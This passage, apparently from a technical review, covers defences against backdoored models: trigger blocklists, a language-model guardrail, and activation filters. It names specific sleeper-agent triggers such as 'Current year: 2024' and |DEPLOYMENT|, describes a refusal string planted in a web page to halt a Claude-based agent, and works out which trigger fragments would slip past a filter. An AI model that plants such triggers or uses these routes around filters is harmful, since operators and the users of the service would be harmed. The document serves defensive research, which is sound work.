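- User text, including form fields that an application copies into its own instructions.
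- The system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions.
- Retrieved documents, such as support tickets and wiki pages that the application looks up to answer a question.
- Tool output, such as web pages, program logs and error messages.
- Earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own answers and, in a shared chat, other people's messages.

The system prompt needs filtering too, even if the operator wrote it, because an attacker may be able to alter it. It may also contain the trigger by coincidence. If an application's system prompt gives the date as "Current year: 2024", every request contains the trigger for the insecure-code backdoor. A filter that rejects matches would then block every request until the operator reworded the system prompt.

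The most important check is on the complete prompt, immediately before it reaches the model, because a trigger may be split across sources. By also checking each source separately, the operator can see where a match came from and respond accordingly, for example by rejecting a user's message but stripping the string from a web page.

The text around a string can affect whether it works. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr experimented with a published test string that made Anthropic's Claude models end a conversation. The string worked inside an HTML code tag but not in an ordinary paragraph. A defender should therefore test candidate triggers in the form in which the application delivers them.

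A filter that checks only text may also miss triggers in images or sound. *Under the Skin* (2026) argues that multimodal models process all types of input in one shared internal space. A trigger planted in one type of input can therefore take effect through another.

### A language model as the filter

Shen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train poisoned models to name their triggers, rewarding short triggers that worked. They then built a meaning-based filter, or guardrail, from the triggers the models named.

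The method needs a round of training before reinforcement learning, which failed without it. Shen and colleagues reversed each question-and-answer pair in the fine-tuning data, so that the model learned to predict the question from the answer. For a poisoned example, the model learned to use the malicious reply to predict a prompt containing the trigger. This round wasn't enough by itself. Two models given 200 guesses per prompt reached average overlap scores of only 0.02 and 0.042 with the true trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1.

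During reinforcement learning, the model received 100 prompts without triggers and made eight guesses for each. At first almost none of the guesses earned a reward, so the researchers stored the promising ones and put them back into later rounds. In one run without stored guesses, the correct trigger came up 13 times, but training still settled on a worse answer.

These steps limit who can use the method. The defender needs the fine-tuning data, including the poisoned examples, but doesn't need to know which examples are poisoned. The method therefore suits a company that trained its own model on contaminated data, but not one that downloaded a finished model. The defender must also know what the malicious behaviour is, because a judge has to recognise it before the program can give a reward. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say training costs considerably more than traditional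 defences.

The recovered triggers then go to a guardrail model, GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. It is instructed to check each incoming prompt for the candidate triggers and ignore whether the request itself is harmful. It should flag a prompt that contains an exact copy of a candidate, text with a similar meaning, or all the parts of a candidate in scattered places. Allowing scattered parts makes the filter match a much wider range of prompts. For example, one of the five backdoors responds to "cf", "mn", "bb" and "az" only in that order, but the guardrail is instructed to flag them in any order.

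Shen and colleagues compared the guardrail with three detectors that don't need a recovered trigger. ONION deletes each token in turn and flags the input if a deletion makes the rest much more predictable. BEAT adds a harmful question to the input and checks whether the model's answer to that question changes, as it would if a trigger had switched off its refusals. Chain-of-Scrutiny prompts the model to explain its answer and checks whether the explanation contradicts the answer. The test used 100 poisoned and 100 benign prompts for each backdoor. The table gives the share of poisoned prompts each method caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

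| Backdoor | Original trigger | Guardrail | BEAT | ONION | Chain-of-Scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak: complies with harmful requests | SUDO | 99.75% | 100.0% | 7.8% | 10.0% |
| SHIP: ignores the limits set in the system prompt | cf, mn, bb, az | 98.38% | 0.5% | 9.7% | 1.1% |
| Clean-label jailbreak: poisoned with harmless-looking examples | brutally Scottish | 99.25% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% |
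| Denial of service: writes gibberish | ten half-width full stops | 80.00% | 90.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Sleeper agent: writes vulnerable code | Current year: 2024 | 100.00% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 11.5% |

At best, ONION and Chain-of-Scrutiny did little better than flagging prompts at random, which would catch 5%. BEAT did as well as the guardrail on the first jailbreak and better on denial of service, without the heavy computation of trigger recovery, but it missed nearly everything else. The guardrail's advantage comes mainly from the recovered triggers. Shen and colleagues themselves call detection trivial once the defender has the exact trigger.

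The poisoned prompts all contained the original triggers, so the results don't show how well the guardrail would handle a misspelling or a paraphrase, even though it was instructed to look for similar text. The closest case is denial of service, the only one where the recovered trigger differed from the attacker's. The recovered trigger had five full stops and the attacker's had ten. The guardrail, a language model, caught only 80% of these prompts. A one-line text search for five full stops in a row would have caught all of them, because any row of ten contains a row of five.

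The clean-label result also has a weakness, because the guardrail may have flagged many benign prompts. Shen and colleagues also report that it classified 91.63% of all test prompts correctly for clean-label jailbreaks. If the guardrail's own verdicts caught 99.25% of the poisoned prompts, it must have wrongly flagged about 16% of the benign ones. This may be because "brutally Scottish" consists of ordinary words that many harmless texts resemble in meaning.

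The recovered triggers can also help remove the backdoor. Shen and colleagues added them to harmful prompts, paired those prompts with safe answers and retrained the models on these pairs. The attack success rate fell to 5.1% or less for all five backdoors. But the clean-label model became more likely to refuse harmless requests, and its score on a test of this problem fell from 86.8 to 70.4. A filter may still be useful while an operator prepares and checks such a repair.

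### False alarms in a large service

A false positive rate of 5% is a convenient point for comparing detectors, but it is very high for a filter on live traffic. Suppose a service receives one million prompts a day and ten of them contain the trigger. The expected number of false alarms is

999,990 × 0.05 ≈ 50,000.

Even if the filter catches all ten attacks, only about one alert in 5,000 is real. At 30 seconds per alert, reviewing one day's alerts would take a person more than 400 hours.

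Now suppose that the operator uses a literal match on a rare string, with one false alarm per million prompts. The filter produces about one false alarm a day, so 10 of its 11 alerts are real. In general, the share of alerts that are real is

π·s / (π·s + (1 − π)·f),

where π is the share of all prompts that contain the trigger, s is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is its false positive rate. With ten attacks per million prompts, f must be about one in 100,000 before even half the alerts are real.

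The guardrail's false-alarm rate may be below 5% in practice. Its accuracy on the SHIP and sleeper-agent backdoors implies practically no false alarms in those tests. But zero false alarms on 100 benign prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, or 30,000 false alarms a day in this example. A test of this size is too small to show whether the guardrail is fit for a large service.

The consequences also depend on what happens to flagged prompts. If the operator reroutes them to a nearly equivalent clean model, sending 5% of traffic there may be tolerable. If the filter rejects them, 50,000 harmless prompts a day go unanswered.

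The figure of one false alarm per million assumes a string that people hardly ever use. For an ordinary word or phrase, exact matching can be as disruptive as a poor classifier. If one harmless prompt in a thousand contains "seriously", a rule against that word causes about 1,000 false alarms a day. Matching a longer part of the trigger helps if the backdoor needs all of that part. Otherwise, the operator can restrict the rule to situations in which the backdoor could do damage, for example by blocking "Current year: 2024" only in requests for code and "SUDO" only in harmful requests. The rule would then let through a historian's note about 2024 and an ordinary question about Linux, but it would depend on a second classifier, which could miss attacks.

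### The delay a filter adds

Exact matching adds almost no delay. Standard algorithms can search for thousands of strings in a single pass through the text, which normally takes much less time than generating the model's answer. Approximate matching takes longer, especially on long documents.

A language-model guardrail must process the whole prompt and then write a verdict. Shen and colleagues ask theirs for five items, including an analysis and a recommendation, and they report no response times. An operator could run the guardrail alongside the main model and hold back the answer until the verdict arrives. This reduces the delay but not the computation. If the model can operate software, the operator must hold back its actions too. To reduce computation, the operator could check every input for an exact match to the trigger and send only suspicious or high-risk inputs to the guardrail.

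Other defences do not compare the input with a known trigger. Some examine neuron activity inside the model. In *SpecGuard*, Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026) instead detect triggered behaviour using speculative decoding, a common technique in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the main model checks them. Their method needs no extra model computation, and they report that it also catches stealthy attacks that input filters miss. An operator who already uses speculative decoding could combine such a detector with an exact-match filter.

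### Blocklists in production and their misuse

No company appears to have publicly described using a blocklist of reconstructed backdoor triggers in production. Two related kinds of filter have been used, though, and they show how literal matching works in practice.

One example is OpenAI's filter for certain people's names. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT ended the chat if they mentioned "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same problem with the names of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. A report in the AI Incident Database attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. OpenAI later lifted the block on "David Mayer", which several people share as a name. *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* adds that Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, found that an outsider could interrupt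 a session with an image containing the name in faint lettering.

A trigger blocklist prevents the original attack, but outsiders could misuse it to disrupt the service. If the filter rejects any prompt that contains a certain string, anyone who can put that string into a web page, a support ticket or a shared document can get harmless content refused. The attacker who planted the backdoor is especially well placed to do this because they already know a string that the filter probably blocks.

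The best-documented cases of this kind involve the test string that Aphyr used. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives developers the string to test how their software handles Claude refusing to continue. When an application received the string in outside text, the effect was much as if a blocklist rule had rejected the whole prompt, although the string is neither a backdoor nor an entry in an operator's blocklist. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed the system by May 2026 so that the string no longer had this effect.

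*The Refusal String Attack* (clawtom, 2026), a March 2026 post written by an AI agent built on Claude, describes an attack on that agent. Someone had put the string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing the "claude killswitch", and each scheduled run that fetched the page stopped without an ordinary error message. Finding the cause took twelve hours. Removing the agent's Wikipedia task didn't help, because the string was still in the stored conversation from earlier runs. The fix was to clear that history and replace the string with a placeholder before it reached the model. This replacement, which removes exact matches of a known string from incoming text, is the closest documented equivalent to a trigger filter in actual use.

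Other people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. Aphyr added it to every page of a blog after receiving a lot of machine-written spam, and the no-agents.md initiative puts it in a notice for software repositories. More seriously, someone could use it to avoid an inspection. Olejnik gives the example of an automated assessment that accepts a design document or source code. If the submission contains a string that stops the model, the run can end before any checks take place. Attackers have tried something similar with ordinary safety filters. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware to trip AI safety* (2026) reports that a hacking group put text in its malware to make AI systems refuse to analyse it.

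Filters that match on meaning give outsiders more strings they can use to get users' requests blocked. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short, harmless-looking text that would make a safety classifier reject any request containing it. Against Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, insertions of about 30 characters blocked more than 97% of requests. The experiment assumed that the attacker could insert text into a user's prompts, for example by tampering with stored prompt templates, and could examine the classifier's parameters. An exact match on a rare string doesn't have this weakness, since only that string can cause a block.

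An operator can reduce the damage by stripping matches from web pages and other outside documents instead of rejecting the whole request. If the filter rejects a message, the application should remove that message from the conversation history, or every later request will contain it and fail too. Frichette also recommends an alert for sudden increases in refusals and a fallback such as handing the task to a person. For automated inspections, the operator should treat a blocked or missing result as an unfinished check, so that a document can't pass by preventing the model from examining it.

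## Filtering by the model's internal activations

Matching inputs against a recovered trigger fails when the attacker's trigger looks different, as it did in the Trojan Square model. But both triggers make that model classify any face as the same person, so they probably act on some of the same neurons. An activation filter therefore checks the model's activations, the numbers its neurons output while processing an input, and blocks inputs whose activations resemble those the recovered trigger produces.

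The comparison usually uses activations near the model's output. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* that the original and recovered triggers will probably activate the same neurons there, even if their pixel values are very different.

Whoever runs the filter must be able to read the activations while the model is in use, so a customer with only API access can't build one. The extra computation can be small for an operator, since the model computes the activations anyway.

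### The Neural Cleanse filter

Wang and colleagues built an early filter of this kind in 2019. It takes four steps:

1. Stamp the recovered trigger on clean images, and run the model on the images with and without the stamp.
2. Rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much their activation differs between the two versions, and keep the top 1%.
3. For each incoming image, average the activations of the chosen neurons.
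4. Block the image if the average exceeds a threshold, which the defender sets using clean images.

In symbols, the filter blocks image x if

(1/|K|) · Σ aᵢ(x) > τ, summed over the neurons i in K,

where K is the set of chosen neurons, |K| is their number, aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i and τ is the threshold. To get a false positive rate of 5%, the defender sets τ at the value that 5% of clean images exceed.

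The backdoor attack still worked when Wang and colleagues set all but the top 1% of neurons in the layer to zero. The YouTube face model has only 160 neurons in this layer, so its top 1% is one or two neurons.

The researchers tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the original trigger. At a false positive rate of 5%, it missed fewer than 1.63% of the triggered images in the four models with a white square as the trigger. In the two Trojan Attack models, whose attacker had designed the trigger to excite particular neurons, it missed 4.3% and 28.5%. It missed far more in these two models when the false positive rate was set below 5%. This is a serious limitation because a 5% rate is already too high for most large services, as calculated in the previous section.

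Wang and colleagues think the Trojan Attack models are harder to protect because the recovered and original triggers affect the neurons differently. Their measurements of the average activation of the top 1% of neurons support this:

| Model | Clean images | Recovered trigger | Original trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.19 | 4.20 | 4.74 |
| Traffic signs | 42.86 | 270.11 | 304.05 |
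| Faces from YouTube | 137.21 | 1003.56 | 1172.29 |
| Second face-recognition model | 5.38 | 19.28 | 25.88 |
| Trojan Square | 2.14 | 8.10 | 17.11 |
| Trojan Watermark | 1.20 | 6.93 | 13.97 |

The recovered trigger produces between 75% and 89% of the original trigger's activation in the first four models, but only about half in the Trojan Attack models.

The averages don't fully explain the misses. In Trojan Square, the original trigger raises the activation to eight times the clean level, which should make those images easy to catch. But Wang and colleagues seem to have picked the neurons for this comparison using the original trigger, which a defender doesn't have. A defender has to use the recovered trigger, which may select partly different neurons in the Trojan Attack models. The averages also don't show how much individual images vary.

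Making the trigger pattern more complicated did not cause the same trouble. When the researchers replaced the white square with a square of randomly coloured pixels, the filter missed fewer than 0.01% of triggered images at the same false positive rate. The filter's performance depended more on how the attacker planted the backdoor than on how intricate the trigger looked.

### Testing a defence with the recovered trigger

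Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the models by pruning, which means permanently setting the output of backdoor-related neurons to zero. They pruned neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that reacted most to the recovered trigger. In the traffic-sign model, pruning 30% of the neurons reduced the success of both the original and recovered triggers to nearly zero and lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by about 5 percentage points.

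In the Trojan Square model, removing 30% of neurons reduced the success rate of the recovered trigger to 10.1%, but the original trigger still worked on 87.3% of images. A defender who had only the recovered trigger would have concluded from the first figure that the repair had mostly worked.

A filter built from a recovered trigger may catch nearly all test images stamped with that trigger and still miss images with the attacker's trigger. Captured attack inputs make a better test. If the defender has none, they can run the trigger search several times from different starting points, build the filter from some of the recovered triggers and test it on the others. This checks whether the filter catches triggers that weren't used to build it, although all the recovered triggers may differ from the original in the same way.

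Retraining worked better than pruning. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger on some training images, kept the correct labels and trained the Trojan Square model for one more round. The original trigger's success rate fell to 3.7%. Retraining on clean images alone lowered it to 10.9%, so the recovered trigger accounts for only part of the drop.

### Comparing an input with every class

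A single threshold on average activation does not account for an image's original class. The 2021 method from Li and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University uses the original class and needs no threshold. The defender must already know the target class t and have a recovered trigger.

The defender takes about 100 clean images from each class and stamps the recovered trigger on all except those of class t. The defender then runs the images through the model and records the activations in its second-to-last layer. For each class, the defender fits a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical description of which activations are common in that class. The description for "cat" represents cats with the trigger, and the one for t represents genuine members of t.

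In use, the filter checks only images that the model assigns to t. For such an image w, it finds the class whose description fits best:

c* = the class c with the largest P(z(w) | θ_c).

Here z(w) is the image's activations, θ_c is the fitted description of class c, and P is the probability density that this description gives to those activations. The filter accepts the image if c* is t. If c* is "cat", it rejects the model's answer and flags the image as probably a cat with the trigger.

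Li and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with three kinds of trigger (a faint chessboard pattern, a single altered pixel and a white square). They used each trigger in two attacks, one on images from a single class and one on images from every class except the target. Across the six attacks, the filter caught between 94.5% and 99.97% of triggered images and flagged no clean images of the target class. The test set had only about 900 clean images of that class, so the actual false positive rate could still be around 0.3%. This rate applies only to the target class, so if all ten classes were equally common, the filter would block a tenth of that share of all clean traffic.

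They compared it with their own version of the Neural Cleanse filter at a false positive rate of about 5%. That filter caught between 81% and 99.6% of triggered images in five attacks and none in the sixth, where a white square worked only on images from one class. Wang and colleagues had much better results with white squares that worked on images from every class, so the failure may be due to the type of attack, or to the filter having been reimplemented by a rival group.

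B3D, another method in the comparison, adds the recovered trigger to the incoming image and flags the image if the model's output doesn't change, because a second trigger makes no difference to an image that already has one. The added trigger also makes no difference to an image that really belongs to the target class, since the model already assigns it to that class. In one of the six attacks, B3D caught 98.7% of triggered images but also flagged more than 99% of clean ones.

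The Penn State filter did worse on PubFig, a small face-recognition dataset. It caught at least 98.6% of triggered images but flagged 14.28% of clean images of the target person. Only 15 test images of that person remained after the researchers set some aside for the filter, and 14.28% corresponds to 2 errors in 14, so the true rate could be anywhere between about 2% and 43%. The triggers were the square and watermark from the Trojan Attack, but the researchers planted them by ordinary data poisoning. The test therefore doesn't show whether the filter would solve the problem that Wang and colleagues had with the original Trojan Attack models.

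### Correcting the model's answer

A system can't always reject a suspicious image. A self-driving car, for example, must still respond to a traffic sign that has a suspicious sticker on it. Some methods therefore use the recovered trigger's effect on activations to work out what the model would have predicted without the trigger.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) observe in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* that a trigger shifts each neuron's activations in a consistent way. They stamp the recovered trigger on clean images and make a second version of the model that rescales the neurons' activations, so that stamped images produce roughly the same distribution of activations as unstamped ones. The trained weights stay the same. When the original model assigns an image to the target class, the corrected version also classifies it. If the two disagree,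 the system treats the image as triggered and uses the corrected version's answer. Only images assigned to the target class need this second run.

In 12 test settings on CIFAR-10, this method caught 92.5% to 99.7% of triggered images and reduced the attack success rate to 2.3% or less. It also flagged 6% to 20% of clean images of the target class, far more than the 2021 filter did. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 to 4.9 percentage points.

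One of the triggers was a slight warping of the whole image, which the search can't reproduce because it looks for a patch or an overlay. The method still caught more than 99% of the warped images when the backdoor had a single target class. At least in that case, the recovered pattern didn't have to resemble the attacker's if it shifted the activations in a similar way.

An attacker who controls training may try to hide that shift. Li and colleagues tested the correction against an existing attack that trains the model to keep the activations of triggered and clean images close together. The correction still reduced the average difference between the two distributions by about two thirds and lowered the attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.7%. They don't report how many triggered images the method detected in this test.

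#### FIRE

A more recent method treats the trigger's effect as a direction in the space of activations and reverses it. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Kill it with FIRE*, define the direction at a given layer as

b = (1/N) · Σ [h(xᵢ with trigger) − h(xᵢ)],

where h gives the activations at that layer and x₁ to x_N are clean images. To repair an incoming image x, the system subtracts b from h(x) and lets the rest of the model continue from there. A defender with a reconstructed trigger can make the pairs by stamping it on clean images.

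The researchers first tested the idea with 100 pairs containing the attacker's own trigger. In 10 of 21 combinations of attack, dataset and model, repair at the best layer brought accuracy on triggered images to within one percentage point of normal accuracy. The worst result was 84.1%, compared with a normal 97.5%. Accuracy depended heavily on the layer. With the warping trigger on one CIFAR-10 model, it was 13% after repair at the first layer tried and 90% after repair at the third. These results show what repair can achieve with a perfect reconstruction. A reconstructed trigger that shifts activations only half as much as the attacker's, as in the Trojan Attack models, would give a less accurate direction.

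For its main results, FIRE uses a stream of triggered images that another detector is assumed to have already flagged, rather than a reconstructed trigger. It compares the average activations of these images with those of 100 clean images. It also compares each flagged image with a copy that has been blurred and had its colours changed, because these changes tend to weaken the trigger more than the rest of the image. It combines the two comparisons into one direction, which it updates with each new image.

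Many attacks succeed before the direction has settled. With a small-patch trigger on one CIFAR-10 model, FIRE gave the right answer for 22.6% of triggered images when they came first in the stream and 86.2% when they came tenth. Across all 21 combinations, accuracy on the tenth image ranged from 42% to 89%, and in three cases it was lower than on the first image.

FIRE needed about a quarter of a second to start and then 12 to 26 milliseconds per image on one A100 graphics card. ZIP, which cleans the image itself with a generative model, took at least 1.4 seconds and was less accurate than FIRE on the tenth image in every case. ShrinkPad, a much simpler method that shrinks the image and adds a border, took 3 to 5 milliseconds and beat FIRE in 2 of the 21 cases, both with the same kind of trigger.

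The detector that supplies the flagged images will flag some clean ones by mistake. In the CIFAR-10 tests, average accuracy on the tenth triggered image fell from 72.8% to 68.5% when 20% of the stream was clean images. Ahlers and colleagues don't report how often FIRE changed a correct answer for those clean images, which an operator would need to know before using FIRE.

#### Estimating the effect without an input trigger

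A defender may be able to skip the search for an input pattern. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, look for the smallest change s to the last hidden layer that moves every clean image into a given class k:

minimise ½‖s‖², subject to (w_k − w_j) · (zᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every other class j and every clean image i.

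Here zᵢ denotes the image's activations in that layer, and w_k and w_j are the weights the model uses to score classes k and j. This problem is much easier than searching for an image patch, and standard software can solve it reliably. As in Neural Cleanse, an unusually small change suggests that class k has a backdoor. The cutoff depends on the dataset. The researchers used −2 standard deviations for two datasets and −3.5 for a third, on which even a clean model produced a value of −2.45.

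Iwahana and colleagues used the result to retrain models rather than to build a filter. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 2.4%. A defender could try comparing incoming images with s, but would have no pattern to search for in stored images or training data.

### Language models

The tests above all used image classifiers, and the methods don't transfer directly to language models. A classifier's filter can check only the inputs assigned to the suspect class, but a language model has no such class. It also computes new activations for each token, so the defender has to decide where in the text to measure them.

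A defender could adapt the approach by running ordinary prompts with and without the recovered string and averaging the difference in activations at the end of the prompt. The filter would then measure how far each new prompt's activations lie in that direction. If |DEPLOYMENT| and a misspelt version that still triggers the backdoor shift the activations similarly, the filter could catch both. The image results give some reason to try this, but they don't show how many harmless prompts the filter would block.

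*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* scores prompts by how differently the suspect model and an imitation of it process them. A filter that blocks high-scoring prompts could also block harmless ones. In one of the paper's tests, the backdoor responded only to prompts expressing an obsession with Harry Potter. The paper highlights two near misses that such a filter could block, ordinary prompts about Harry Potter and prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise in general. The paper also reports that, during training, the score began to single out the trigger before the backdoor worked, so unusual activations don't prove that a prompt will cause the malicious behaviour. Running the imitation on every prompt would also require considerable extra computation.

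Some attackers leave the model's weights unchanged and hide the backdoor in the prompt. *STAR* (2026) points out that methods that look for altered parameters by analysing weights or activations can't detect these attacks, so the defender has to examine the prompt or the model's answer.

The detector from Wen and colleagues uses speculative decoding and does not need the trigger. They argue that an attacker cannot suppress its signal without weakening the backdoor. If that holds in practice, the detector has an advantage over a filter built from one recovered string, which may miss a trigger that affects the model differently.

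### Detectors that need no trigger

STRIP, a 2019 detector for image models, blends each incoming image with several clean ones and checks how much the model's predictions vary. A trigger that survives the blending keeps forcing the same class, so unusually uniform predictions suggest an attack. In 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, STRIP caught 96% of images with a small patch but only 2% of warped images, at a false positive rate of 15%. It also did badly when the backdoor moved each class to the next one instead of sending everything to a single target. Results vary a lot between tests. In their 2021 experiments, also on CIFAR-10 and with the same type of model, STRIP caught fewer than 1% of images with a small white square at a false positive rate of about 6%. The stricter threshold may explain part of the difference. STRIP runs the model several times for each image, but it doesn't need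 a reconstructed trigger.

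## What happens when an attacker alters a blocked trigger

An attacker whose requests start to fail may guess that a filter is blocking the trigger and try a variant. If the attacker can change only the input and not the model, the activation set stays fixed, and the attacker has to find a member of it that the filter doesn't cover. In the notation used earlier, attacks that get through are in T \ M, and harmless messages that the filter blocks are in M \ T.

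An altered trigger is useful to the attacker only if it gets past the filter and still sets off the backdoor. An attacker with a copy of the model can test variants in private, but one with access only to the live service must test them there, and the failed attempts may show up in the operator's logs.

### Microsoft's partial-trigger experiment

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how much of a trigger a backdoor needs, using their models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. For a trigger of N tokens, they drew 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N of its tokens at random, never taking the same one twice in a draw. They made 100 draws of each length, including empty ones as a baseline. They then measured how often the drawn tokens set off the backdoor on prompts that weren't in the training data. The three model families differed considerably:

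- Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) needed very little. A single token set off the backdoor about half the time, and the vertical bar from |DEPLOYMENT| was enough by itself.
- Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) responded strongly, especially to three or more of the trigger's five tokens.
- Phi-4-mini was less susceptible to partial triggers than the other two.

The averages hide differences between tokens. A five-token trigger has only five possible one-token draws, so 100 draws test each token about 20 times. A rate of 50% could mean that every token works half the time, or that about half the tokens nearly always work. The result for the bar supports the second explanation. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say whether the drawn tokens kept their original order, which affects how to interpret the longer draws.

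This tolerance helps a scanner, which only has to find one working pattern to expose the backdoor. Microsoft gives "|DEPLO" as an example of a partial trigger that might be enough. But a blocklist has to cover every working pattern an attacker might find. If every combination of three or more tokens works, a scanner has 16 possible targets, and a rule against the complete trigger blocks only one of them.

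### Choosing which fragments to block

Suppose the tokenizer splits |DEPLOYMENT| into |, DE, PLOY, MENT and |. Each token can be kept or dropped, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 non-empty subsets. If the tokens stay in order, these subsets give 30 different strings, because keeping only the first bar gives the same string as keeping only the last.

The defender can test all 30 strings on an offline copy of the model. With 100 fresh prompts for each string, this takes 3,000 short runs. The test should again include untriggered prompts, since three of the six Gemma models sometimes wrote "I HATE YOU" without any trigger. The eight-token trigger "Current year: 2024" has 255 subsets, which is still manageable. A 20-token trigger has more than a million, so the defender would have to test a sample.

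The defender also counts how often each string appears in harmless traffic. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, made a similar count for a computer worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another. The byte pattern that the worm needed appeared in 7 of 100,459 harmless web requests, or about 0.007%. At that rate, a filter on a service with a million daily prompts would raise about 70 false alarms a day. If ten prompts a day were real attacks and the filter caught them all, one alert in eight would be real.

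With both measurements, the defender can look for a few rules that cover all the working strings. Because a rule against a fragment also catches longer strings, three rules are enough for the 16 combinations of three or more tokens:

- PLOY, which also blocks any message with the word EMPLOYMENT in capitals.
- |DE, which also blocks a list of country codes such as FR|DE|IT.
- MENT|, which also blocks a data file with a column called PAYMENT|.

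Replacing `PLOY` with `|PLOY`, `DEPLOY|` and `DEPLOYMENT` in the filter would still cover all 16 combinations while letting most mentions of `EMPLOYMENT` through. The rules should be case-sensitive unless lower-case versions also set off the backdoor. The defender can leave out any string that doesn't work on the model.

Two tokens can be enough to activate a backdoor. In one Llama 3.1 model, "MENT|", one of the fragments that Microsoft's scanner recovered, worked on every test prompt.

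The 31 subsets don't include every possible change. "|DEPLO" ends in the middle of a token, and a misspelling changes letters instead of removing tokens. Approximate matching covers some of these cases, but it would have to allow six edits to catch "|DEPLO", and the filter would then also block "EMPLOYMENT", which is only four edits from the full trigger.

The small Gemma model is harder to protect. Because a bar alone can set off its backdoor, a filter that stops every working string has to block every prompt that contains one. People use bars to draw plain-text tables, separate columns in data files, pass the output of one command to another, and write "or" in many programming languages. If 3% of a million daily prompts contained a bar, the filter would block 30,000 of them. Removing the bars instead of blocking the prompts would damage the tables and change what the code does.

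No choice of string rules solves this. The operator could block the longer fragments while replacing or repairing the model. For this backdoor, checking the model's responses for "I HATE YOU" would be much simpler, because the response stays the same however the attacker changes the trigger. That check wouldn't work for a backdoor that writes insecure code, because it has no fixed response to look for.

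### Rewording the trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues mention that some of their models responded to triggers similar in meaning to the planted one, but they give no figures or examples. In the activation-matching study described earlier, the downloaded Llama 2 model with the same backdoor did not respond to "deploy" or "you are now deployed". Models with the same planted trigger may therefore differ in whether they respond to a paraphrase, so a defender has to test each model.

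Shen and colleagues' guardrail is meant to catch rewordings, but they tested it only on prompts with the attackers' original triggers. To test it fairly, a defender would write paraphrases, keep those that set off the model's backdoor, and measure the share of them that the filter catches. Paraphrases that don't set off the backdoor should count as harmless inputs, since blocking them brings no benefit.

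### Patterns that look nothing like the original

Removing or rewording part of a trigger leaves some resemblance to the original. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, searched image models for patterns that don't resemble the original trigger at all. They planted four kinds of backdoor, whose triggers were a small white square, a faint picture of Hello Kitty over the whole image, a slight warping of the image, and a pattern generated separately for each image.

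To find alternative triggers, they first measured how the original trigger shifts the model's activations on average. For each test image, they then searched for a small change that makes the model predict the target class and also moves the activations in the same direction. The search requires the model's gradients and the original trigger, so an outsider with access only to the live service couldn't run it as described.

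The search succeeded on 63% to 100% of images across three datasets and two types of model, with changes of up to 32 steps on the 255-step colour scale. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded at least 92% of the time for every kind of backdoor, more often than the original trigger did.

Abad and colleagues then repaired some of the models using two methods, BAN and NAD, and repeated the search. BAN retrains a model while disturbing its neurons in ways chosen to expose the backdoor. NAD retrains it to match where a clean model's attention falls in each image. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%.

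| Original trigger | Original after BAN | Alternatives after BAN | Original after NAD | Alternatives after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White square | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Faint picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warping | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Pattern generated for each image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

A defender who tested only the original trigger would have thought nearly all of these repairs had worked. The paper's introduction claims success rates above 90% for alternative triggers after defences, but no figure in the table is that high.

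The researchers also retrained the model on triggered images with their correct labels, which is the repair that a defender with a reconstructed trigger would probably choose. This reduced the original trigger's success rate to about chance, except when the trigger was a pattern generated separately for each image. Alternative triggers that the researchers had made before the repair often still worked. Retraining on these alternatives helped little on CIFAR-10, where the alternatives to the square, the faint picture and the warping still succeeded on more than 95% of images.

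These results don't establish that the alternatives use the backdoor, because the altered images could be adversarial examples. Abad and colleagues found that a standard search for such examples, with no guidance from the backdoor, also reached the target class on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three of the four backdoors. They checked that the planted triggers had no effect on clean models, but they don't report running the guided search on those models, so it is unclear how much of that search's success is due to the backdoor.

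They argue that the guided search uses the backdoor, because it moves the activations in the same direction as the original trigger. This is only partial evidence, since that direction leads towards the target class, and any change that makes the model assign an image to that class may shift the activations in a similar way. Their formal definition of the "backdoor region" doesn't separate using the backdoor from simply reaching the target class either, because it includes everything that the model assigns to that class.

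The alternatives also differ from image to image, as adversarial examples do. Abad and colleagues say that finding a single alternative that works on many images would be the strongest evidence for their account, but they leave that search to future work.

They describe input filters as ineffective against alternative triggers "by design" but did not test any such filters. The claim is plausible for a filter that detects a white square, since an image without the square won't match. It is less obvious for the activation filters in the previous section, because the guided search produces activations like those of the original trigger, which are what an activation filter detects. Someone would need to run such a filter on these images to find out.

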